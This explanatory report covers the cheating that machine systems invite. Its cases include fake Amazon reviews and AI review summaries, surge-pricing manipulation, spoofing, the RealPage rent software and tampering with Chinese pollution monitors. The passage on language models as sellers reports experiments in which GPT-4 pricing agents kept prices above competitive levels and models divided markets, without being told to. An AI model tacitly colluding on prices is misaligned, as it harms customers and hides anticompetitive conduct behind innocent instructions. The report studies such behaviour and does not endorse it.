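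Millions of people write genuine reviews, but only a small pool of people take refund deals, so the same names appear on many products whose sellers buy reviews. Gandhi and colleagues searched Amazon data for people who had given five stars to several such products and found about 27,000, or 7% of the reviewers they examined. These people wrote almost half of the five-star reviews on products whose sellers the researchers had seen recruiting reviewers, but only 0.6% of the reviews on honest products. In *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) argue that sellers cannot easily avoid this pattern because it follows from the economics of the market. Sellers in the Facebook groups also wanted reviewers who had already posted other reviews, and those earlier reviews link the products.

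The method still makes too many errors to be used to punish sellers automatically. Gandhi and colleagues report that it classifies 86% of products correctly. If 50 of 1,000 products have purchased reviews, and the method misclassifies 14% of those products and 14% of the rest, it would flag 43 products correctly and 133 wrongly. A platform could still use the flags to decide which sellers to investigate.

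### Can people or AI models spot a fake?

AI models can now write a plausible review in seconds. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them real Amazon reviews and half written by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and recognised 35.8% of the AI-written ones. They distrusted glowing reviews, including genuine ones.

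Seven leading AI models from early 2025 did no better on the same reviews. They were right 36% to 50% of the time and recognised only about 9% of the AI-written reviews, mainly because most of the models classified almost every review as real. Both the models that write reviews and those that could detect them have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to today's models. The seven were also general-purpose models, and the study cites earlier work in which a model trained specifically to detect fake reviews did well. An honest customer may also ask an AI model to write up a real opinion, so a review can be AI-written without being fraudulent.

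Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mass-produced fraud unless they reliably check that reviewers bought the product. The cost of fake reviews is consistent with this. In the Facebook groups, sellers pay mainly for the product and hardly anything for the writing, so AI saves them little. On a site that accepts reviews from anyone, most of the cost is the writing, which AI makes nearly free.

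Fake reviews are more effective when they are better written. In an online shopping experiment with 4,900 people, British government researchers found that badly written fake reviews made people 5.3% less likely to choose a product, while well-written ones made them 3.1% more likely. For products costing more than £80, well-written fake reviews produced a 9.2% increase. Participants were not spending their own money, so they may have chosen less carefully than in a real shop. A banner saying that the site moderated misleading content made no significant difference.

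Being suspicious of reviews does not help shoppers much if they cannot tell which products have fake ones. Gandhi and colleagues paid 401 people for accurate guesses about whether particular Amazon products had bought reviews. On average, people gave a 42% chance to products with bought reviews and a 39% chance to products without them. In a smaller follow-up, 100 people could also read the reviews, and the averages were 35.2% for products with bought reviews and 34.8% for those without. Teaching people what to look for may work better. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) estimated from an experiment that fake reviews cost consumers about 12 cents for each dollar spent, and that an educational message reduced this loss by 44%.

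### What the platform gains from policing

A shopper who knows that some ratings are false, but not which ones, marks them all down. In the model by Gandhi and colleagues, a product's quality is the share of real buyers who would give it five stars. The quality a shopper expects is

*P* × (quality if the seller bought reviews) + (1 − *P*) × (quality if the seller is honest)

where *P* is the chance, in the shopper's view, that the seller bought reviews. Suppose a rating means a quality of 0.8 if the seller is honest and 0.4 if not, and *P* is 30%. The shopper expects 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68. That is too high for the cheat and too low for the honest seller, who has to compete by cutting the price.

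Fake reviews mislead customers and take sales from honest sellers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, the 2025 version of the model estimates that products with bought reviews sell 27.2% more units than they would in a market without fakes, while honest products sell 4.4% fewer.

The incentives of the platform, which takes a share of each sale, are less clear. The 2024 version simulated what would happen to the products in its sample if Amazon removed all fake reviews, if shoppers started trusting the ratings, or both.

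| Simulated market | Platform revenue | Shoppers' welfare, compared with a market without fakes or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes, and shoppers distrust ratings (as now) | $18.59 million | −0.68% |
| Fakes, but shoppers trust ratings | $18.90 million | −0.79% |
| No fakes, but shoppers still distrust ratings | $18.44 million | +0.15% |
| No fakes, and shoppers trust ratings | $18.77 million | 0 |

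If Amazon deletes fake reviews but shoppers don't realize it, its revenue falls by 0.8%, because sellers who used them lose sales and shoppers remain wary. If shoppers also learn that the ratings are honest, revenue rises by 1%. Amazon earns the most when the fakes stay and shoppers believe the ratings, though this is unlikely to last once enough people have bought bad products. Shoppers do slightly better when they distrust honest ratings than when they trust them, because sellers who cannot stand out through ratings compete harder on price.

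These differences are small and depend on the model. The text of the 2024 version concluded that fake reviews slightly benefit Amazon, although the revenues in its table suggest the opposite. The revised version (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentive to police them is still limited. The model also leaves out customers who stop using a marketplace after several bad purchases. Amazon claims to have spent more than $500 million and employed over 8,000 people in 2019 to reduce fraud and abuse of all kinds. But a platform gains more from a public purge than from a quiet one, and it has little reason to pay for deletions that nobody would notice.

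### Fake reviews in AI summaries

In August 2023 Amazon began showing AI summaries above the reviews. The software picks out topics that many reviews mention and checks whether the mentions are positive or negative. It then writes a short paragraph from the results. Reviews that mention none of these topics do not affect the summary.

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that AI summaries give fake reviews extra weight. Real customers describe varied experiences, while paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at greater length. Suppose a product has 80 genuine reviews, half of them positive, and 20 fake positive ones, so 60% of all its reviews are positive. Suppose also that all 20 fakes mention the topics chosen for the summary, but only 30 of the genuine reviews do, and half of those are positive. Then 35 of the 50 reviews on those topics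 are positive, or 70%. A shopper who reads only the summary, or uses an AI agent that does, gets a more favorable impression than the star rating gives.

Amazon's summaries fit this account. Products that were more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than similarly rated products on the same page of search results. The difference disappeared among expensive products, for which refunding reviewers costs more and fakes are probably rarer. After the summaries appeared, sales ranks worsened by about 10% for products that Amazon itself sells, which hardly ever have fake reviews, and improved by about 20% for the products of likely manipulators. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because Zhai and Ching had to infer which products had fakes from indirect signs, and the two groups' sales ranks may have been diverging for other reasons.

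Making the software better at finding common topics would make this bias worse. To reduce it, the summary would have to leave out or discount suspicious reviews, such as those by people who keep reviewing the same group of products.

### Rules, fines and the reviews that remain

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake reviews. UCLA Anderson Review puts the maximum penalty at almost $52,000 per violation. The ban covers payments that depend on a review being positive, so it applies to the refund deals on Facebook. In the $25 example, a fake review that stays up for 53 days earns the seller about $11. A seller who faced even a 1 in 4,000 chance of the maximum fine would lose money on average.

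Few sellers may face even that chance of a fine. In the study of Facebook groups, about 70% of the products could be matched to American trademark records, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. An American agency will struggle to collect fines there. The platforms are easier to act against, and the British regulator has concentrated on them. It began investigating Amazon and Google in 2021, and Quartz reports that both have since agreed to changes, Google in January 2025. Amazon promised to make it easier for customers and businesses to report fake reviews.

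Regulators also need to know whether such promises work, but they cannot judge this from the number of reviews a platform removes. Suppose a site deletes 200 million fake reviews one year and 250 million the next. If people tried to post 300 million fakes in both years, the number that remained fell from 100 million to 50 million. If attempts rose from 250 million to 330 million, the number that remained rose from 50 million to 80 million. Some of the deleted reviews may also have been genuine, and outsiders cannot check the counts because they never see the reviews that a filter blocks before publication.

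Outsiders can estimate how many fake reviews remain. Overgoor and colleagues developed a method that uses only public data, and it found 92.2% of the reviewers whom other evidence had already linked to recruiting. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that researchers had seen in Facebook recruiting groups. A regulator could apply the method every year to see whether the share of suspicious reviews falls. The estimate may be too low if recruiters find new reviewers or change how they work, because the researchers tested the method on kinds of campaigns they already knew.

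## Does pricing by software end overcharging or open new ways to manipulate prices?

Pricing by software has ended at least one old form of overcharging. Uber drivers in New York mostly avoided the padded airport routes that taxi drivers took. But the software sets prices based on the supply and demand it detects, and people can fake both. Pricing programs can also keep prices high without being instructed to, and prosecutors have accused competing landlords of raising rents through a shared program. A taxi detour costs one passenger a few dollars, while these newer abuses can raise the price for everyone in a market.

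### What happened to the taxi detour

Researchers cannot easily tell which route a fair driver would have chosen, because the best route changes with the traffic. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) therefore pairs New York taxi trips with Uber trips that ran between the same two places and began within 15 minutes of them, so that both drivers faced the same traffic. The main comparison uses 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016. Dowlatabadi worked for Uber, which supplied the Uber trip records.

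On a short ride within Manhattan, a driver earns more by finding the next passenger than by stretching the trip, and taxis and Uber cars drove almost the same distance. With these short rides as the baseline, taxis' routes were 8% longer than Uber's on airport trips with a metered fare, mostly to or from LaGuardia. The difference was 7% with local passengers and 8.9% with visitors. Between Manhattan and JFK airport, where taxis charged a flat $52, they drove less than 1% further.

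The JFK result also counters the objection that Uber drivers had better navigation, which should have helped at least as much on those longer trips. The detours did not save time either. Between Midtown and LaGuardia, taxi drivers who took the longest route needed about 5% more time than those who took the tunnel. The drivers who knew this trip best made the most detours, so unfamiliarity with the route does not explain the detours.

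An 8% detour on a ten-mile trip costs the passenger $2 at $2.50 a mile. New York had about 18,000 metered airport trips a day, so passengers paid roughly $36,000 a day for the extra distance. Liu and colleagues estimated that they also lost half a minute per trip, or 150 passenger hours a day.

Uber's fares were still metered in 2016, even to JFK, so its drivers could have gained from detours. The study attributes the difference to the app. Passengers could watch the route on a screen, and they rated 73.5% of trips. Uber adjusted the fare on 1 trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while taxi passengers complained about only 1 trip in 6,356. But even without an app, taxi drivers took direct routes to JFK because the fare was flat. *Friend or Foe?*, a study of a ride-hailing company that added flat fares to its metered ones, also found that drivers took more efficient routes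 on flat-fare trips, and then on metered ones too.

Some temptation to overcharge remained despite monitoring. In 2016 Uber multiplied its fares when demand was high, so at a multiplier of 2 an extra mile paid $3.50 instead of $1.75. The published version of *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* reports that Uber drivers took longer airport routes at such times. The 2019 draft put the difference at under 2%. Passengers also tended to give lower ratings to drivers who left the suggested route for a shorter one, which discouraged drivers from taking shorter routes.

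### Who can check an upfront fare?

Later in 2016 Uber began charging riders a fixed amount in advance. Relihan explains in *Are ride-hailing platforms keeping their drivers honest?* that the company still paid drivers by time and distance and covered any difference. A detour could still earn the driver more, but Uber paid for it. In 2022 Uber replaced the time-and-distance formula in several American cities with an algorithm "based on several factors", according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). If the app fixes a driver's pay before the trip, a detour takes more of the driver's time without raising the pay.

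The passenger no longer needs to watch the route, but has no published rate to check the price against. Drivers have also lost a way to check their pay. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. Since 2023 its software has calculated the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber does not show drivers what the passenger paid and bars them from asking.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with 258 British drivers who used data protection law to obtain their records from Uber, covering 1.5 million trips. Uber's average share was still 25% after the change, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. After paying the driver, Uber earned £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips, up 38% from £8.47.

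The average percentage Uber keeps per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares rises, because it takes a larger percentage of expensive trips. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50 total, which is 31%.

Drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 to £19.06. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour. These drivers had volunteered their data and may have had more complaints than most of Britain's 100,000 Uber drivers. The number of drivers and the demand for rides also changed, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that the new pricing caused the fall. A larger share for Uber also does not amount to fraud. But Uber now has information that both drivers and passengers lack, whereas the earlier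 information gap was between driver and passenger.

Lyft, Uber's American rival, chose to disclose more. From February 2024 it guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after outside fees, and showed the split for every trip. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses data on 47 million Lyft rides in and around Los Angeles and estimates that drivers worked 8.6% to 33.3% more hours and earned more per hour. It also reports some evidence that the new information led drivers to act strategically.

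### Drivers who log off together

Surge pricing raises fares to attract drivers when too few are available, but the software counts only drivers who have the app open. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told a television station that they all switched off their apps about five minutes before a plane landed and switched them on again once the fare had jumped. In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, Youn (2019) quotes a driver who said the surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19. The drivers blamed low pay and said Uber took 35% to 40% of the fare. Uber replied that the practice was not widespread and that it had safeguards against it, and Lyft threatened to remove drivers who did it.

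*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple model to show when drivers gain by logging off to raise the fare. Two drivers are waiting, an average of 1.5 passengers want a ride, and the base fare is $20. If one driver logs off, the fare rises by a third of the maximum surge, and if both do, it rises by the full surge. If only one logs off, the driver who stays online is sure of a passenger, while the one who logged off returns to the app and gets a passenger only half the time.

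| What the drivers do | Average earnings with a surge of up to $24 | Average earnings with a surge of up to $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $15 each | $15 each |
| One logs off | $28 for the driver online, $14 for the other | $22 for the driver online, $11 for the other |
| Both log off | $33 each | $19.50 each |

With a maximum surge of $24, logging off pays only if the other driver does the same, so the drivers must trust each other, and those who wait at the same airport every night can build that trust. With a maximum of $6, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so the scheme fails even though both would gain from it. Uber limited the surge at Reagan National after the reports. A cap may not always work, though, because in versions of the model where high fares drive passengers away, a small surge can be safer for drivers to provoke than a large one.

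Ride-hailing fares at Reagan National jumped repeatedly late in the evening, and the jumps did not follow the number of passengers landing. Schröder and colleagues compared price data for 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar jumps in places including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. These jumps do not prove manipulation, because only the companies can see when drivers log off.

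Drivers who log off together to raise fares may earn less as a group. In *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) show that this tactic can be stable, meaning that no driver gains by abandoning it alone. But where drivers and riders are numerous enough, it lowers drivers' total earnings. Some get the high fare, others accept a lower one than they would otherwise have earned, and everyone waits longer. Riders may pay less on average, although some cannot get a car while the drivers are offline. Yu and colleagues propose a minimum fare, which makes it less attractive to log off and wait for a better price.

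Other researchers have proposed bonuses for drivers who stay online, or a period in which the fare cannot change. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that in all these models drivers can manipulate the price only because they know the surge rule. Keeping the rule secret would make manipulation harder, but it would also create the opacity that British drivers complain about.

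### Sham orders in financial markets

Traders can similarly fool pricing software with orders they do not mean to fulfil. An exchange publishes an order book of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Many trading programs treat a large number of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise, and raise their own bids. A trader who wants to sell for more can therefore place large buy orders, sell to the programs that react, and cancel the buy orders before anyone accepts them. The United States explicitly banned this form of spoofing in futures markets in 2010.

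Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, used a program that did this within fractions of a second. It earned him about $1.4 million in less than three months in 2011. In November 2015 he became the first person convicted under the ban, and a judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017, citing his trading records. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders had accepted about 36% of his small orders, the ones he wanted to trade, but only 0.08% of his large ones.

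Before computers took over, traders also bluffed by placing orders they meant to cancel, but they had to fool people who would recognise them the next day. Software made the bluff faster and easier to repeat thousands of times. It also made the bluff easier to prove, because the exchange records every order and cancellation, whereas nobody keeps such a record of needless car repairs. Prosecutors still have to show that a trader meant to cancel from the start, because honest trading firms cancel most of their orders too.

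### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

Drivers who log off and traders who spoof deceive a pricing program from outside. Pricing programs can also keep prices high with nobody deceiving them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let two simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each program kept a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the round before. After each round it updated one entry:

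*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* · [*π* + *δ* · max *Q*(*s′*, *p′*)]

Here *s* is the pair of prices from the last round, *p* is the price the program has just charged, and *π* is the profit it made. The last term is the best value in the table for the next round, multiplied by *δ*, which sets how much future profit counts. The number *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old. With 15 possible prices, each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs often tried random prices at first, then gradually relied more on the table.

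The goods cost 1 to make. Two competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and two sellers acting as one company would charge about 1.92. The programs typically reached 70% to 90% of the extra profit from acting as one company. In the main setting they reached 85%, or profits about 44% above the competitive level. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price, to see what kept prices up. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually raised their prices back to near the old level. The initial price cut was almost always unprofitable.

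An example shows why such punishment is enough to deter undercutting. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 a day at the competitive price, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 14. If the rival never reacts, the undercutter earns an extra 4 a day. If the rival reacts by cutting its price for two days, during which both earn 6, the undercutter gains 4 on the first day and loses 8 over the next two. A program that tries low prices often enough records these losses in its table and stops undercutting.

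Pricing programs reach high prices only in some conditions. Programs that gave future profits less weight earned less, and with more sellers the gain fell, to 64% for three and 56% for four. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews the research, adds that high prices also depend on the timing of price changes and on what the programs can observe. A violation of competition law generally requires some kind of agreement between sellers, so companies whose programs reach high prices independently may not have broken any law.

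#### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. The government created the database to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets each station's software follow rivals' prices almost instantly. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster.

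Their 2020 working paper estimated that the software raised average profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year after both had adopted it. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents, or about a euro for a full tank.

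Better pricing alone does not easily explain this pattern, since stations with no rivals should then have gained too. The delay is also consistent with programs that take time to learn. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had the software. They also did not know how it worked, so they could not check whether it punished price cuts.

#### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the two-seller experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In each round, each seller's model received past prices and profits, wrote notes to itself and chose a price. Its instructions were to make long-run profits for its company and did not mention cooperation. Within 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level.

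Small changes to the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the models were reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With other wording, profits came close to what a monopoly would earn. The models' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. A company could therefore cause collusion with an innocent-looking instruction, and a court would find no order to collude. A language model that sells goods can also make false claims about them, but it can overcharge without doing so.

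Language models may avoid competing in other ways. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which models ran companies that sold several products. Without communicating, the models divided the market so that each company specialised.

### Are the experiments too simple?

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real shops. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. That would take more than 2,300 years for a seller who changed prices once a day and about eight years for one who changed them every five minutes, and costs and competitors would change many times in either period. A company could train a program in a simulated market first, but the program would then have to learn to deal with rivals unlike the one it practised against. Language models weaken the objection more, because they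 come already trained and raised prices within a few hundred rounds.

Some economists also suspect that high prices in such experiments come from poor learning. A program that stops trying new prices too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable, and it would then look collusive without punishing anyone. The forced price cut in the main experiment is evidence against this, because the rival reacted and the cut lost money. Poor learning may still explain high prices set by other programs, and the remedy would then differ, since a better program would compete harder.

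Most experiments also use two similar sellers with the same kind of program, while real markets have more sellers using different programs. In the simulations, the gain shrank as sellers were added, which suggests that a town with two petrol stations is at greater risk than a large online marketplace. Researchers have begun to test markets in which different language models compete, as in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

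The German margins are the strongest reason to take the experiments seriously, although they come from one product with unusually visible prices.

### One pricing tool for competing landlords

Competitors can coordinate much more directly by handing their pricing to the same company than by using programs that learn separately, which may or may not end up colluding. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to align their prices.

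A hypothetical landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month and considers raising the rent by $100. If nearby landlords keep their rents unchanged, eight tenants leave, and income falls from $200,000 to 92 × $2,100 = $193,200. If the others raise their rents too, only two tenants leave, and income rises to 98 × $2,100 = $205,800. Each landlord therefore wants some assurance that the others will follow, and shared pricing software that they all trust can provide it without a meeting.

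RealPage's software could also help tenants, for example by lowering rents faster when demand falls. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with such software did cut rents more in bad times and raised them more in good times. But their data fitted coordination among landlords better than ordinary competition, and they estimated the extra cost at about $25 per flat per month. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put it at $70 in a December 2024 report, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what rents would have been without the software.

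#### What the federal settlement changed

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 and that a judge approved the deal the following May. Under the main terms listed in CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and the data it uses to train certain models must be at least a year old. The software may not accept its own recommendations automatically unless the landlord turns this feature on. ProPublica reports that RealPage must also stop the market surveys that gathered confidential information. A monitor will oversee the company for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025). RealPage paid no damages and admitted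 no wrongdoing.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much this achieves. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the deal a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The German study partly supports this criticism, since the petrol stations' software needed only public prices. But landlords often give new tenants private discounts, which a program limited to advertised rents cannot detect. That makes rivals' price cuts harder to punish, so the restriction on data probably does some good.

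Renters have received more from the landlords. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class action settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is about a tenth of the White House estimate for a single year, although the estimate also covers landlords outside the case.

Several states are still pursuing their own claims. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents already covered by the private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed in June to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

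#### State laws

States have also tried to regulate pricing software like RealPage's. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 covers every industry. It forbids companies to use or distribute a shared pricing tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure others into adopting the prices the tool recommends.

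New York's law applies only to rental housing but goes further there. It bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents, and it took effect in December 2025. RealPage sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. At the end of September 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked the law while the case continues, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on that argument, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Two weeks later the state asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

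The dispute affects more than housing. If a recommended price is protected speech, states will struggle to ban shared pricing tools outright and may have to prove an agreement in each case. California's approach, which targets agreements and pressure, is less vulnerable to this argument but easier for careful companies to avoid.

### Who gains and who loses

Taxi detours mostly hurt passengers who did not know the city, and a passenger who knew the way could object. Knowing local rents does not help a tenant when every nearby landlord uses the same pricing software.

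| Abuse | Who gains | Who pays | What researchers or courts have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi detours | the driver | passengers, especially visitors | about $2 per metered airport trip |
| Drivers logging off together | some drivers | some riders, and sometimes other drivers | a surge of $10 to $19, but no count of rides |
| Spoofing | the spoofer | traders whose programs react | $1.4 million in one case |
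| Programs that learn to keep prices high | competing sellers | all their customers | margins up 28% between two German stations |
| A shared rent tool | landlords and the software company | tenants | estimates of $25 to $70 per flat per month |

These figures cannot be added up because they come from different countries and years, and some count the cheat's profit while others count the customers' loss. The amounts for surges and spoofing come from people who talked or were caught. Estimates of margins and rents also depend on a competitive price that nobody observed.

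The available evidence does not establish the net effect, even for ride-hailing alone. The comparison of taxi and Uber routes shows how much New York passengers saved on detours in 2016, but not what they pay now that software sets the whole fare. The British study found higher fares after 2023 but did not show how much of the rise came from the new pricing. Uber has the data to answer this, while outsiders have had to collect it from individual drivers.

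The gap would be easier to close for petrol. Assad and colleagues had data on every price change at German stations but had to guess which stations used pricing software. A regulator that also required stations to report how they set prices, and since when, could measure the software's effect directly.

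## Do machine measurement and identity checks stop cheating?

In China, reported air pollution rose by about a third when automatic stations took over from city officials. In one Indian state, a payment system with fingerprint checks cut the share of public wages that went missing from about 31% to 18%. Both improvements came from removing a person who could record a false number. Chinese officials then turned to manipulating the air around the stations and the companies that ran them. In India, stricter checks cut genuine recipients off from food, and criminals began to copy fingerprints.

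### When China's air monitors became automatic

Since 2005 China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and for years the cities' own staff supplied the pollution figures. A mayor who wanted a promotion could restrict local factories, which would reduce jobs and tax revenue, or have the staff underreport pollution.

The government replaced this arrangement with stations that send their readings directly to a national network. The rollout began with 74 major cities around the start of 2013 and reached the last of 367 cities about two years later. Because cities switched on different days, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) could compare readings just before and after each switch, in 654 separate tests. Switching on a monitor does not change the air, so a sudden jump in reported pollution that day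 points to earlier under-reporting.

When machines replaced officials' reports, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres wide) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the machines are accurate, officials had been leaving out about a quarter of the pollution. A new instrument may read somewhat differently from an old one, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a jump. Residents also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

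Automation reduced manipulation of the pollution data, but researchers disagree about how much it cleaned the air. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that the monitors led officials to act against a larger number of polluting firms, target them better, and reduce pollution overall. The effect was stronger where officials had little room to manipulate the data. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data to cover places without a station as well. It found that pollution fell by 3.2% next to the automatic monitors compared with areas farther away, because local governments concentrated their efforts near the monitors. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), the effect faded with distance and was small and not statistically significant for whole cities.

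If the area around the monitors makes up a tenth of a city and becomes 3.2% cleaner while the rest stays the same, the city's air improves by 0.32% on average, but its official reading improves by 3.2%. Nobody has falsified the data, because the monitors correctly measure the air around them. This is gaming, but it still did some good because the monitors are in urban areas where many people breathe the cleaner air. However, HKUST warns that the monitors became less representative of their cities, so a central government that rewards officials based on these readings may reward the wrong officials.

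### Changing the air at the sensor

Other officials went further and manipulated the stations' readings. In Xi'an, investigators caught local officials stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removing it when the readings looked too low. In Hunan province, the city of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water near two monitoring stations during smog, according to Caixin Global's *What bad air Hunan officials use mist cannons to fool pollution meters* (2018). The city had bought the trucks to control dust at places such as construction sites.

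The news site Sixth Tone reported a similar case in the city of Shizuishan, where an anonymous internet user raised the alarm and two sanitation officials received public warnings. It also cited engineers' estimates that such a spray lowers PM10 by 20% but the finer PM2.5 particles by only 5%. A 20% cut would bring a reading of 135 down to 108, hiding most of what automation had exposed, but only while the truck is spraying. Regulators can therefore make spoofing harder by setting targets for PM2.5 instead of PM10.

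A pollution monitor can also mislead when it is off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examined a station in Jersey City that local officials were suspected of shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013. The station took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had issued a pollution alert. The local government bases these alerts on its own forecasts, so the people responsible for the monitor knew in advance which days were likely to have high pollution.

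### Contracts for the companies that run the stations

China's central government knew about the manipulation, and in 2016 it stopped letting cities run the stations. It divided the country into 12 lots and hired six private firms to run two lots each. No firm could win both lots in a province that had been split. The environment ministry paid all the operating costs so that cities would have no financial leverage over the firms monitoring them.

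The cities could still buy other things from these firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) compared each city's contracts with its own station operator to those with the other five firms. After the reform, the probability that a city had given its operator a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, meaning they would be 57 or under at the next National People's Congress. Cities with older leaders showed no effect.

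Reported pollution fell once a city had signed a contract with its operator, but pollution measured by satellite did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement that the reform had brought in these cities. At the upper end of that range, the reform made things worse. Officials also took fewer actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station than against firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Actions over noise and water pollution did not change in this way, so a general loss of interest in the environment is an unlikely explanation.

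The evidence is indirect. Satellite readings are less precise than ground readings, and cities chose whether to sign contracts, so those that signed may have differed from the rest. Fisman and colleagues argue that this probably makes their estimate too low, since some operators may have lowered the readings in the hope of a later contract. None of this required anyone to bribe an operator or alter the software.

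### Fingerprints and missing wages in India

India's rural employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year on public projects. Local officials record who worked, and their records trigger the release of wages. An official can steal by inventing a household, by claiming wages for a real person who did no work, or by taking a cut when a worker collects their wages.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards that tied wages and pensions to the recipient's fingerprints. Locally hired bank staff checked the fingerprints and paid out the cash in the village. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the system. After two years, households in the subdistricts that went first earned 24% more a week from the wage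 scheme than households in the control subdistricts, while the government spent no more. The researchers estimate that leakage, the share of spending that never reached workers, was 18% in the first group and 30.7% in the control group.

These percentages are uncertain because they had to be corrected for the many households that held several job cards. After the correction, a difference this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger for a simpler measure, the gap between what officials recorded and what households reported, which shrank by about 25 rupees per household per week.

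| Kind of theft | How common in control areas | Change with smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for households that did not exist | 11% of households | no significant change |
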